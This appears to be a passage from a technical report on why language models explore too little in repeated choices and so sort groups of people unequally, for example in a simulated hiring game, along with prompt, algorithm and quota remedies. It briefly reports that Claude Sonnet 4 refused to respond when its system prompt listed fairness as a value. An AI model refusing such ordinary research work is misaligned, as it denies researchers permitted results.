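Fitting a single learning rate means assuming that a learner responds equally to good and bad surprises, so Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) fitted two in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, play pairs of slot machines. Its learning rate was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

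These rates make the effect of an early win very hard to undo. If a machine pays 1 or 0 and its estimated value starts at 0.5, one win raises the estimate to 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.94. Each loss then lowers it by only a tenth, so it takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5.

Uneven weighting could also explain the slow learning in the planet game. If a model learns more slowly from losses than from gains, a single fitted rate would fall between its two true rates, and closer to the lower one when losses are common. When the planets were equal, three-quarters of visits failed and the fitted rates were lowest. The rates rose when the better planet succeeded on three-quarters of visits. This is only a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and Wang and colleagues did not fit separate rates.

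Claude gave more weight to results that confirmed its own choice. It weighted good results more heavily than bad ones for the machine it had chosen, and did the reverse for the other machine when Schubert and colleagues showed it that result too. When the prompt attributed a choice to someone else, Claude gave good and bad results equal weight.

This suggests an easy remedy, which is to describe the record of past decisions as another person's. That might correct the weighting, but the record would still be just as lopsided, and in Toma City a lopsided record was enough to bias people who had only watched someone else choose.

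Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks to earn as much as possible in the same games, and these networks developed the same asymmetry. Uneven weighting may therefore be a good way to earn rewards in such games rather than a defect. But it still leaves one option neglected, and a developer who trains a model only to earn more in tasks of this kind could strengthen the habit.

### Deciding too early

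In the hiring game, the highest stratification score belonged to o3, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Another study found almost the opposite for o3's predecessor, OpenAI's o1. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 attempts, o1 discovered 177 elements, while people discovered 42 on average, GPT-4o 35 and Llama 3.1 70B 25.

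The paper distinguishes two reasons to try an element: uncertainty, because the player has rarely used it, and *empowerment*, the prospect that it will open up many further combinations, as "human" does and "alien" does not. The older models favoured elements they had used little but gave almost no weight to empowerment. Raising the temperature, up to 1, made them favour little-used elements more strongly but did not change the weight they gave to empowerment, so they tried more new combinations, most of which failed.

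Pan and colleagues then looked inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in a series of layers. The internal signal that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1, the one that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, and the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72. They infer that the model in effect chooses an element before it has worked out what that element could lead to. Switching off the empowerment signal made the model rely on empowerment even less, which shows that the signal matters. Their claim about timing has weaker support, because early layers carry the identity of each word. If a model picks some elements far more often than others, identity alone will predict many of its choices, even if it makes those choices in later layers.

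This account also applies poorly to the hiring game, which has no equivalent of empowerment because trying a Weki doctor does not unlock new kinds of applicant. The hiring models lacked the tendency to try options they had little information about, which is the one kind of exploration that the older models did show in Little Alchemy. A strong model may also have memorized recipes from Little Alchemy, a popular game, but there is no published guide to the Tufa and the Weki.

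### Reasoning before the answer

In simple tasks, more reasoning helps keep models from committing to an option too early. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning increased directed exploration. It brought the models up to human levels in a game with two fixed options, but not in one with four options whose average rewards drifted over time.

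*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reasoning improves how models interpret evidence more than how they collect it. In the experiment, people and models were given four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the odd one out. To separate poor sampling from poor inference, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player collected. The gap between the best possible success rate and that figure is due to poor sampling, and the gap between that figure and the player's actual success rate is due to poor inference.

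Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models lost an average of 5.1 points through poor sampling and 2.9 through poor inference. People lost more through poor inference (5.8 points) than through poor sampling (1.5).

The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one, and the language models did so less often than people. They sampled poorly because they relied too little on the evidence, which is not quite the same as exploring too little. The study is more useful for separating the causes, because its fitted model has a term for repeating the last choice, which the planet study lacked. This habit was strongest in several of the weaker language models, and extended reasoning tended to reduce it.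 Fixed preferences for particular buttons were more persistent and remained in some of the best models.

The most recent evidence of under-exploration itself comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose laboratory experiments in ten small batches, with real results looked up from seven existing datasets. The search spaces ranged from 301 to about 159,000 candidates. With or without reasoning, the models avoided candidates whose results were hard to predict. They also kept proposing close variants of what they had already tried, and did so more with reasoning.

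Akke and colleagues also tested for slow updating and found the opposite, overreaction. A second language model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each model believed in each ingredient at every step. If a learner weighs evidence properly, its current beliefs don't predict which way they will move next. These models' beliefs moved too far with each batch of results and then tended to move back, and the first batch moved them about three times as much as later ones. This fits better with the high learning rate for good news that Schubert and colleagues found, although the test did not separate good news from bad.

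The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but how strongly it stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare the chosen candidates were. An explicit instruction to explore did not change any measure of exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models cannot recognise which options would be informative. If they are right, reward-based training, which others have used to reduce greedy choices in bandit tasks, may be less effective here, because it mainly corrects a model's failure to act on knowledge it already has.

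The researchers trace the problem to the record of past results in the prompt, which seems to make the models return to whatever it contains. To test this, they gave the models a statistical tool that had learned from the results and could suggest candidates. With both the tool and the record, the models explored somewhat more. With only the tool, they sought out uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does. Some of that exploration came from the tool, since it generated the suggestions. But the models' stated intentions also matched their choices more closely, so the tool probably does not account for all of it. The change had no clear effect on the quality of the candidates the models found.

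In a hiring game with four villages, the prompt includes every option, so the record of past choices would have to limit exploration in some way other than leaving options out. After twenty rounds, the record might contain fifteen Tufa hires and one Weki hire, and a model drawn to what it has already seen would be more likely to pick a Tufa again. Akke and colleagues did not test a task with so few options, though they note that their result agrees with earlier reports on older models in bandit problems.

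## Changing what the model is told

The easiest remedies change only the text that the model reads, so anyone who can edit a prompt can try them without new software or access to the model's weights. Some restate the model's aims, while others change the information it gets about the candidates or how much of its own record it is shown. Researchers have useful evidence on extra facts about candidates and on the names of the options, but very little on clearing the record or telling a model that it is being unfair.

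### Instructions to be fair

Wu and colleagues tried three appeals to fairness in the hiring game. The simplest added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the request for good hires. Another described Toma City as a town with a shared norm of valuing diversity. The third used the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation begins, to list equality and fairness among the assistant's values.

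The appeals lowered stratification in some cases, but by much less than a bonus for varied hiring did. Wu and colleagues plot each model's scores but don't give the numerical values. Claude Sonnet 4 has no score for the system prompt because it refused to respond when given that prompt.

One likely reason for the weak effect is that "fair" can mean several things. Even complete stratification would count as fair and diverse if the model considered only how many jobs each village gets. The model could also interpret fairness as judging applicants on past results, which is how the sorting begins. The problem is also visible only in the pattern over many rounds, since no single choice looks unfair.

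Feedback about the pattern might therefore work better than a general appeal. A program could point out halfway through that four of the five Tufa hires so far have gone to jobs in the doctors' class. Wu and colleagues did not test such feedback, but the success of their bonus gives some reason for optimism, since it also gave the models something concrete to aim for. The feedback would be difficult to time, though. After ten rounds, each village has only two or three hires, and with so few, even random hiring would score between 0.9 and 1.25 on the stratification index. That is above the 0.84 that people score over a full game, so early feedback would often flag a consultant who was hiring without bias.

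### Requests for reasoning

Asking models for reasons before each answer, to keep them from committing too early, lowered the scores of most leading models in the hiring game, but often by too little to be statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score of any model outside the reasoning class, 1.79, when it answered directly. The lowest score among the leading models was 0.89, from Qwen 2.5 72B when asked for reasons first, which is close to the human average and far above the random baseline of 0.25.

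For some variants of the game, Wu and colleagues state the scores both with and without reasoning:

| Variant | Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ethnic groups, 90% success | GPT-4o | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| Real ethnic groups, 90% success | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Invented groups, success rates from 6% to 87% depending on the job | GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Invented groups, 10% success | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.23 | 0.31 |

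The large drop for Llama 4 Maverick came when nearly every hire failed, so a model that read the record carefully had good reason to try other villages, whereas at a 90% success rate it would have reason to stay. This fits the button-pressing study by Guiomar and colleagues, where reasoning improved inference much more than it improved sampling.

Adding randomness did not make up the difference. At temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5, the models' written reasoning turned to gibberish after seven to ten rounds. When the models answered directly, a temperature of 1.5 significantly lowered the score of only one of the four models with reported results, Qwen 2.5 72B, which still scored 0.91.

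### Facts about each candidate

Wu and colleagues used their refugee resettlement scenario to test what happens when a model is told more about each candidate than their ethnic group. In some runs, the model was also given the candidate's age bracket (one of four), level of education (one of three), or both. In others, it was given the candidate's hair colour (red, green, blue or purple) and tattoo shape (one of three). The program drew every detail at random each round, independently of ethnic group.

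| Details added | Average fall in the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Relevant details reduced the sorting more than irrelevant ones, especially in combination. But irrelevant details also reduced it, and tattoo shape did so as much as age. With age and education together, most models came close to the random baseline, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed around 0.6. Claude started with less stratification than the other models, and extra details did not always lower its score.

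Wu and colleagues suggest that the models attributed the results to these other features and so relied less on ethnicity. The index would also fall if a model's preference among ethnic groups stayed as strong but only broke ties between equally educated candidates. Suppose a model has a firm favourite group for each of the four regions, but chooses that group's candidate only when no other candidate is better educated. With three equally common levels of education, this happens in 4/9 of rounds. The favourite group therefore gets 44% of the places in its region, and each other group gets 19%. If each group gets ten places in all, the index averages about 0.38, compared with 2 for the same model without the education data.

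This dilution depends on education being unrelated to ethnicity, as it was in the simulation. Among real applicants the two are often related, so a model that selects on education also selects partly on ethnicity.

A model can also learn new biases about the added details. Wu and colleagues describe no link between a candidate's age or education and the chance of success, so a model that sorted people by these details was probably following chance results again. For example, a model might send older refugees to the Northern Region because the first one sent there did well. The index would not detect this because it only measures sorting by ethnic group. Wu and colleagues class age and education as protected attributes too. Employers should therefore measure sorting by every detail they add.

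### Names that carry expectations

A developer could also replace group names with neutral codes, but in the hiring game, invented names did not prevent stratification and mostly made its direction vary between runs.

Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception. When it answered directly, the variation between its runs was only 0.30, against 0.45 or more for the other leading models. It repeatedly sent the same villages to the same kinds of job, although the village names should have had no bearing on the choice. The instructions always list the villages and the four sets of jobs in fixed orders, so Claude may have been matching the two lists rather than responding to the names. With reasoning, its variation rose to 0.61.

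Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested the influence of names directly. They use the term *semantic prior* for the reward a model expects from an option based on its name or description. Their task lasts ten turns and has three options, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main results, the rewards do not vary, so trying an option once reveals its exact value. The model reads how often it has chosen each option and the average reward so far.

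The researchers set the task in three scenarios: an explicit bandit problem, a farmer choosing among fields, and a shop recommending clothes. They used four kinds of name:

- meaningless strings such as "f4tjo5"
- adjectives such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive"
- rank labels, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"
- descriptions that call on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert"

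In the helpful version, the best option had the best name. The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst options. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B. Each model played every condition ten times, with the options in a new order each time.

The table gives regret as a share of the worst possible result, so 1 means choosing the worst option on every turn. UCB1, which does not use the options' names, scores 0.15. Its regret comes from trying each option once before staying with the best.

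| Model and scenario | Meaningless names | Helpful rank labels | Misleading rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, bandit | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B, clothing | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo, bandit | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| OLMo, clothing | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, bandit | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gemini, clothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With misleading rank labels in the clothing scenario, OLMo chose the worst option on all ten turns of all ten runs. It also had high regret with misleading names that made no explicit claim about the reward. Its regret was 0.90 with misleading adjectives in the clothing scenario and 0.97 when the best field was named "Arid Desert". The fault therefore doesn't lie only with whoever wrote a label like "Highest Reward", which OLMo had little reason to doubt. The names had little effect on Gemini, except in the clothing scenario with real garments,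 where misleading names raised its regret to 0.56.

In these results, an inherited expectation determines which option a model tries first, and a lack of exploration keeps it from switching. Giving the options neutral names removes only the expectation. That was enough for Qwen3-32B, which went on to try all three options, but not for OLMo, which tried an average of only 1.4 options in the farm scenario and 1.2 in the clothing scenario. OLMo's regret of 0.47 is about what a player would get by picking one option at random and never switching.

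### Negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also ran the task with 100 points subtracted from every reward, so the options gave −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stayed the same, but the models explored much more. OLMo's regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14 with meaningless names in the farm scenario, and from 0.91 to 0.42 with misleading rank labels.

To separate the effect of a reward's sign from the effect of its size, the researchers fixed the model's first choice, set its reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. OLMo and Qwen3-32B were much more likely to switch after a negative reward. The size of the reward had no clear effect. Gemini's switching depended on the sign only in the clothing scenario with real garments.

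Austin and colleagues propose that the models judge rewards against a scale learned from their training data. A greedy learner that initially estimates the reward of every option as 0 would behave in much the same way. When rewards are positive, the first option it tries exceeds that estimate, so it keeps choosing that option, with an average regret of 0.5. When rewards are negative, each option falls below that estimate, so the learner tries all three and then settles on the best, with an average regret of 0.15. OLMo's regret is similar, at 0.47 with positive rewards and 0.14 with negative ones. On this reading, negative rewards lead a model to try more options because the untried ones look better, not because the model is more inclined to explore.

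A developer could use this in the hiring game by scoring a good hire as −1 and a bad one as −2. The greedy learner would then try every village before settling on one. Neither study tested this with groups of people.

### A warning and an instruction to explore

Austin and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt. The first warned the model that names might be misleading and need not match the rewards. The second added "Make sure to explore" to this warning. Qwen3-32B's results with rank labels in the bandit scenario show the trade-off. Regret is measured in points, with a maximum of 500 over ten turns.

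| Addition to the prompt | Regret when labels mislead | Regret when labels help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 395 | 0 |
| Warning | 235 | 32.5 |
| Warning and instruction to explore | 122.5 | 82.5 |

Both additions help if the labels are wrong and hurt if they are right. Let q be the probability that the labels mislead. The combined prompt beats the original if

$$122.5\,q + 82.5\,(1-q) < 395\,q,$$

which holds when q is above 82.5/355, or about 23%. The warning alone is the better choice over part of that range. It beats the original prompt once q passes 17%, and the combined prompt overtakes it only at 31%. A developer who thinks the labels are wrong one time in five should therefore add the warning and leave out the instruction.

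Meaningless option names do better than the combined prompt in both columns. Qwen3-32B had a regret of 80 points with meaningless names and no additions to the prompt. If a developer can rename the options, doing so is safer than keeping suggestive names and warning the model about them.

These thresholds are rough because, with only ten runs per condition, one more run stuck on the worst option would raise average regret by about 40 points. They also don't apply to other settings. In the farm scenario with descriptive names, the warning alone raised Qwen3-32B's regret from 137.5 to 225 when the names misled. The combined prompt lowered it only to 132.5, and it raised regret by 37.5 points when the names helped, so the names would have to mislead more than about 88% of the time for the prompt to reduce regret on average. For Gemini with adjectives, the combined prompt raised regret in every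 scenario, whether the names helped or misled. Gemini already tried all three options without the instruction, which led it to spend extra turns on poor ones.

The results with meaningless names are the most relevant to learned bias, because those names give the model no expectation to overcome. In the farm scenario, the warning only reduced OLMo's regret from 237.5 to 220 points. The combined prompt reduced it to 77.5, and OLMo tried all three options in every run. An instruction to explore can therefore correct under-exploration that doesn't come from expectations about the names.

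Akke and colleagues found no such effect when they told models to explore while planning laboratory experiments. The size of the task may explain the difference. A model choosing among three options, each with a count beside it, can obey the instruction by picking one with a count of zero, but a model choosing among thousands of possible experiments has to work out which ones would be informative. The hiring game has four villages and four classes of job, which makes it closer to the three-option task. The instruction might well help there, but Wu and colleagues did not include it among their prompts.

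### Hidden labels and shuffled order

A model cannot form a preference for a group it cannot recognise. If the prompt described four applicants in identical terms, the model could learn nothing about any village from its past hires. Real applications are harder to strip of clues, and *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) shows how much identifying information can remain. For this report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in situations such as a promotion or a mortgage application. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped, so differences in the documents could not favour either gender overall.

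The models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. When Rozado deleted the gender field but left the names, the models still chose the woman 54.1% of the time, so deleting the field removed only about a third of the imbalance. In a similar test with ethnicity, the original difference was very small, and it disappeared when the ethnicity field was deleted, even though names can also hint at ethnicity.

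Removing names would not always be enough. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes a test by Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King in which dialect was the only clue to the speaker's race. They gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, and asked the models to describe the speaker. The models associated the African American English version with old racial stereotypes. A cover letter or an interview transcript could give a model the same kind of clue.

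Both studies concern single decisions, so they measure inherited bias. A learned bias can form around the same clues even if the model had no prior association with them. Suppose half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that 80% of A but only 20% of B attended Northside School. The prompt omits the applicant's group. If early luck leads the model to always prefer Northside applicants, 80% of its hires will come from A. Hiding the label reduces the imbalance, since a model that always preferred A would hire only from A. It also makes the bias harder to find, because the decisions appear to favor a school rather than a group. Rozado recommends monitoring outcomes by group even when the model does not see the group, so the employer has to keep the labels somewhere outside the prompt.

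The order of candidates is another clue that has nothing to do with merit. In Rozado's gender experiment, the models chose the first candidate in the prompt 57.2% of the time. In repeated decisions, the effect of shuffling the candidates depends on how often it happens. If the program shuffles once at the start of each run, a different group benefits each time, but a model that settles on the first option still keeps choosing the same group for the rest of the run. Austin and colleagues shuffled in this way, and OLMo still hardly explored. If the program shuffles before every decision, a model that habitually picks the first candidate chooses randomly among the groups, which is a crude form of exploration. This works only as long as that habit is stronger than the model's tendency to repeat choices that succeeded before.

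### Clearing the record

Since a learned bias comes from the record of past choices, deleting that record should remove the bias. The model would then judge each applicant as if they were the first. But it would also lose everything else it had learned from the record, including any real differences among the candidates.

A compromise is to clear the record at intervals. If a model picks one of two equally good groups at random and stays with it, that group gets all forty of forty jobs. If the program clears the record after every ten hires, the model picks a group four times, and all four picks match in only one case in eight. But a model that always starts with the first-listed option will return to the same group after each clearing. The planet game suggests that this is common, since the models nearly always began with Planet X. Clearing the record therefore helps little unless the program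 also shuffles the order of the options.

It can also lead to fewer good hires when the groups differ. A model that settles on a group at random every ten hires will lose as many good hires, on average, as one that splits its hires evenly between the groups.

Shortening the record is less drastic than clearing it. In the bandit scenario with meaningless names, Qwen3-32B tried an average of 2.2 of the three options when it read the full list of results, and all three when a program replaced the list with a count and an average for each option. Austin and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model. For the hiring game, no one has published a test of clearing or shortening the record.

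### One trial per group is too few

Telling the model to explore is the most promising change, but it is unclear how much exploration is enough. In the main results from Austin and colleagues, one try reveals an option's value, so a model that tries everything once has all the information it needs. Hiring results are much noisier, so one try reveals less.

Suppose a model follows the instruction and hires one person from each of the four villages in each of the four classes of job, which takes 16 of its 40 rounds. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success. In any one class, there is a 34% chance that some hires succeed and others fail, which makes the villages look different when they are not. The chance of this happening in at least one class is 81%. If the model then treats the instruction as fulfilled and goes back to picking whatever looks best, a village whose hire failed may not get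 another chance in that class.

None of the other changes directly supplies the missing trials of neglected groups. An appeal to fairness may change the model's choices without changing its estimate that one group is better, and a model given more facts about candidates may still use group membership to break ties. Wu and colleagues measured only choices in testing both changes, so their results cannot show whether the models' estimates of the groups improved. To correct those estimates, a model needs repeated results from the neglected groups, and the number it needs depends on how noisy the results are. A prompt to "explore" doesn't specify that number, but a program can calculate and enforce it.

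## Restructuring the decision

Prompting a model to explore doesn't guarantee that it will, but the program that runs the task can require it. The program can also make the task harder or longer, condense the record of past results, or make the choice itself. None of these remedies changes the model or its reward.

### Harder tasks and longer runs

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models explored so little because nearly every hire succeeded. They lowered the success rate from 90% to 10% for every village and job, leaving out the reasoning models because of their cost. At the lower rate, a model that settles on its first success may not find one. With ten openings in a class of job, there is a 35% chance that none of the hires succeeds. Stratification fell, but it dropped below the random baseline of 0.25 only for GPT-4o when it answered directly and Claude Sonnet 4 when it reasoned first.

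The gain was smaller when the success rates were more realistic. The researchers asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed in each job, and used its answers as the new rates. Jobs like doctor had the lowest rates and jobs like janitor the highest. With these rates, GPT-4o scored 0.82 when it answered directly, whereas it had previously scored below the random baseline.

An employer can make successes rarer by setting a stricter standard for what counts as one. If only the top tenth of hires counted, the model would see about four successes in forty rounds and would have less reason to stay with an early favourite. But it would also learn very little, because four successes would be spread over sixteen combinations of village and job class. Nobody appears to have tested this.

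Longer runs helped even less in the test with unequal villages. Only GPT-4o with reasoning showed any hint of learning there, naming the worst village 10% of the time after 80 rounds, compared with 20% after 40. A longer run helps only if the model uses the extra rounds to explore.

Changing the scenario from hiring to refugee resettlement or military assignment also had little effect. The index averaged 1.13 for resettlement and 1.26 for military assignment across five leading models, compared with 1.39 for hiring across the larger set of models.

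### Counts and averages instead of a list

A program can also replace the list of past rounds with a count and an average for each option. This idea owes much of its influence to *Can large language models explore in-context?*, in which Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons a hundred times. One button paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which makes 32 possible prompts:

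- the story (pressing buttons or showing advertisements)
- the framing (neutral, or with a hint to balance exploration and exploitation)
- the record (a list of every round, or a count and an average per option)
- the answer (one option, or a probability for each)
- the reasoning (none, or written out before the answer)

They also varied the temperature. GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so they tried it on only ten configurations, with ten runs each. It often didn't reason when the request to do so appeared only in the system prompt, so in some configurations they repeated the request at the end of each message.

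The table shows how often a run ended in a *suffix failure*, which here means that the model never chose the best button in the last fifty rounds. It also shows how often the model chose the button with the highest average so far, as a greedy learner always does.

| GPT-4 configuration or algorithm | Suffix failures | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|
| List of rounds, no hint, no reasoning | 50% | 52% |
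| Summary, no hint, no reasoning | 60% | 99% |
| List of rounds, hint, no reasoning | 70% | 59% |
| Summary, hint, reasoning requested once | 30% | 93% |
| Summary, hint, reasoning requested repeatedly | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |

Only the configuration with the summary, the hint and the repeated request for reasoning produced good exploration. The summary alone did not help and made GPT-4 an almost perfect greedy learner, the kind that forms a bias between two equal groups. A summary makes it easier to see which option is ahead, but the model also needs something to make it try the others.

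To isolate the effect of the summary, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the successful configuration 40 times with the summary and 40 times without it, for 200 rounds per run. Suffix failures occurred in one run with the summary and five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the summary was essential.

Rewards would not have revealed the problem. The median run with the basic prompt scored 0.63 over a hundred rounds, compared with 0.47 for Thompson sampling, on a scale from 0 (never choosing the best button) to 1 (always choosing it). Many of the basic runs happened to settle on the best button early and did very well. An employer who looked only at the number of good hires could easily prefer the system that explores less.

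Newer models need less help with the arithmetic. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished list of results for five options and asked for the one with the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed. However, each list had the same number of results for every option, so the test does not show what GPT-5-mini would do if its own choices had produced more results for some options than for others. If it simply chose the highest average, it would be a greedy learner. A summary may still help such a model because it makes a count of zero hard to overlook. This may be why Qwen3-32B tried more options with a summary in the study by Austin and colleagues.

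Summaries are also harder to write when the best choice depends on the situation. In the hiring game, a single average for each village hides any difference between jobs. Averaging by village and job class takes sixteen entries, each based on two or three hires. Averaging by village and each of the twenty jobs takes eighty entries, and at least half would be empty after forty rounds. Someone has to decide which jobs to group together, and that decision affects which patterns the model can see.

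Harris and Slivkins tried to automate this step. In their task, the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen, and a program summarized the history by picking out or averaging the past rounds most like the current one. With five buttons, five numbers and a thousand past rounds, GPT-4o found the best button about 50% to 60% of the time when given the better summaries. Linear regression, a basic statistical method, did considerably better. It also beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o in a task where the situations were described in words and the rewards did not follow a linear pattern. This suggests that an ordinary program should do the estimating when the data are numerical, and that a language model is more useful for reading and proposing.

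### Leaving the choice to an algorithm

A conventional bandit algorithm can also make the choice in place of the language model. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides a bandit system into six parts, including the definition of the options, the form of the reward and the rule for exploring. The language model can define the options or predict their rewards while the algorithm controls the exploration.

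In the simplest version, the program makes only the random draw. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for a probability for each button and having a program draw one. Neither of the two configurations that worked this way had suffix failures, but the model kept spreading its choices over all five buttons. The researchers also count this as a failure, because the model did not use what it had learned. Without a hint, summary or reasoning, the median run earned about six fewer successes per hundred rounds than when the model named a button itself. If the groups were equally good, spreading choices this way would not reduce successes and would prevent much of the sorting.

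Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the algorithm more control. Their first method imitates Thompson sampling:

1. The program shows the model the past choices and rewards.
2. For each option in turn, the model predicts the reward.
3. The program chooses the option with the highest prediction and adds the result to the record.

The temperature starts high, so that the predictions vary and different options come out ahead, and then falls over the run. Their second method sets the temperature to 0 and puts the exploration into a formula. If $\hat r_i$ is the predicted reward of option i and $\hat r_{\max}$ is the highest prediction, the program chooses each option other than the favourite with probability

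$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma(\hat r_{\max} - \hat r_i)},$$

and the favourite gets the remaining probability. The constants μ and γ control how much the program explores.

Suppose μ is 4 and γ is 20, and the model predicts a success rate of 0.9 for Tufa doctors and 0.5 for doctors from the other villages. Each of the other villages then has a probability of 1/(4 + 20 × 0.4), or about 8%, of being chosen for an opening, and the Tufa have 75%. A village's probability cannot fall below 1/24, however low the model's prediction for it. But ten openings don't guarantee every village a trial. If the predictions stayed the same, each of the other villages would have a 42% chance of getting no doctor's job in those ten openings.

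Both methods had lower regret than direct choice by the language model in simulated tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5. In tasks built from real text, the first method did about as well as direct choice when the model could infer good options from their descriptions, and far better when the descriptions held no clues. The hiring game is more like the second case because the village names can't be used to predict who will succeed. However, Sun and colleagues did not test groups of people, and the models they used are now old.

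The first method has a weakness for this purpose. Genuine Thompson sampling draws from a wide range for an option that it has rarely tried, but a language model's predictions need not vary more when it has less evidence. The same problem affects an algorithm in *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), which asks a model for several predictions per option and picks the option with the highest value of

$$S(a) = \hat\mu_a + \beta\,\hat\sigma_a,$$

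where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average prediction, $\hat\sigma_a$ is the spread of the predictions and β is a constant, set to 1. If the model answers 0.5 every time for Weki doctors, the spread is zero and the algorithm adds nothing for uncertainty, even if no Weki has ever been hired. A program can avoid this by basing the allowance on its own count of trials, as UCB1 does.

Even UCB1 can be unfair over a short run. Suppose it handles each class of job separately, and the first Weki hire fails while the first hire from each other village succeeds. If all later hires succeed, UCB1 gives each of the other villages three of the first ten openings and doesn't hire another Weki until the fourteenth. A class in the hiring game has only about ten openings, so it would run out before then. Thompson sampling can do worse, since it treated equal groups unequally in the simulation by Bai, Fiske and Griffiths.

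Language models can also narrow down a long list of options. Harris and Slivkins had a model propose films for each of 943 users from a list of 1,682, then ran UCB1 on the proposals for 1,000 rounds. With ten films per user, UCB1 earned an average of 735 points on proposals from Mistral-7B, a small open model, compared with 570 on ten random films. With nineteen films, it earned 675 on the model's proposals, compared with 617 on one random film from each genre.

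The same arrangement would suit an employer with hundreds of applicants, but it would move the risk of bias to the shortlist. If the model never shortlists a Weki applicant, UCB1 cannot try one. The employer would therefore have to check both the shortlist and the final choice for bias.

### Minimum numbers of trials

The most direct solution is a quota that guarantees each group a minimum number of trials. The program can enforce it by showing the model only applicants from groups still below the minimum. Wu and colleagues did not test a quota, but its effect on the stratification index is easy to calculate.

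Suppose each of the four job classes has ten openings, and the program guarantees every village a minimum number of hires in each class. The model then gives the remaining jobs in each class to one favourite village, a different one for each class. The last column uses the success rates from the test with unequal villages (90%, 85%, 80% and 75%) and assumes that every favourite is the best village for its class.

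| Minimum per village in each class | Openings used by the minimum | Stratification index | Expected good hires if villages differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 40 | 2.00 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 16 of 40 | 0.64 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 32 of 40 | 0.08 | 33.6 |

Guaranteeing each village at least one job in each class brings the index below the human average of 0.84, and guaranteeing at least two nearly eliminates the sorting. The quota has to apply within each class because every village gets ten jobs overall even when sorting is complete.

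A quota improves the model's estimates much less. One hire per village is too few to judge by, and a second barely helps. If hires from every village succeed 90% of the time, adding a second hire per village reduces the average gap between the highest and lowest observed success rates in a class only from 34 to 30 percentage points. The program should therefore spread the guaranteed trials over a long run instead of using them all at the start.

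Telling the model which choices the program made may also help, since Claude v1.3 weighed good and bad results equally when the prompt attributed a choice to someone else. Nobody appears to have tested this with a quota.

An employer may not want to allocate jobs by group, or the law may not allow it. A lottery among qualified applicants avoids the need for group labels but is much less effective. If the program fills a random fifth of the openings by lottery and the model gives the rest to the same favoured group in each class, that group still gets 85% of the jobs in the class on average. The stratification index would average at least 1.15.

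### Human review

Many employers rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. A 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. The paper tests how well such review guards against racial bias.

In one study, 528 people screened résumés for sixteen occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The résumés were of similar quality and included names and memberships that suggested each candidate's race. Some participants compared White candidates with Black ones, and others compared them with Asian or Hispanic ones.

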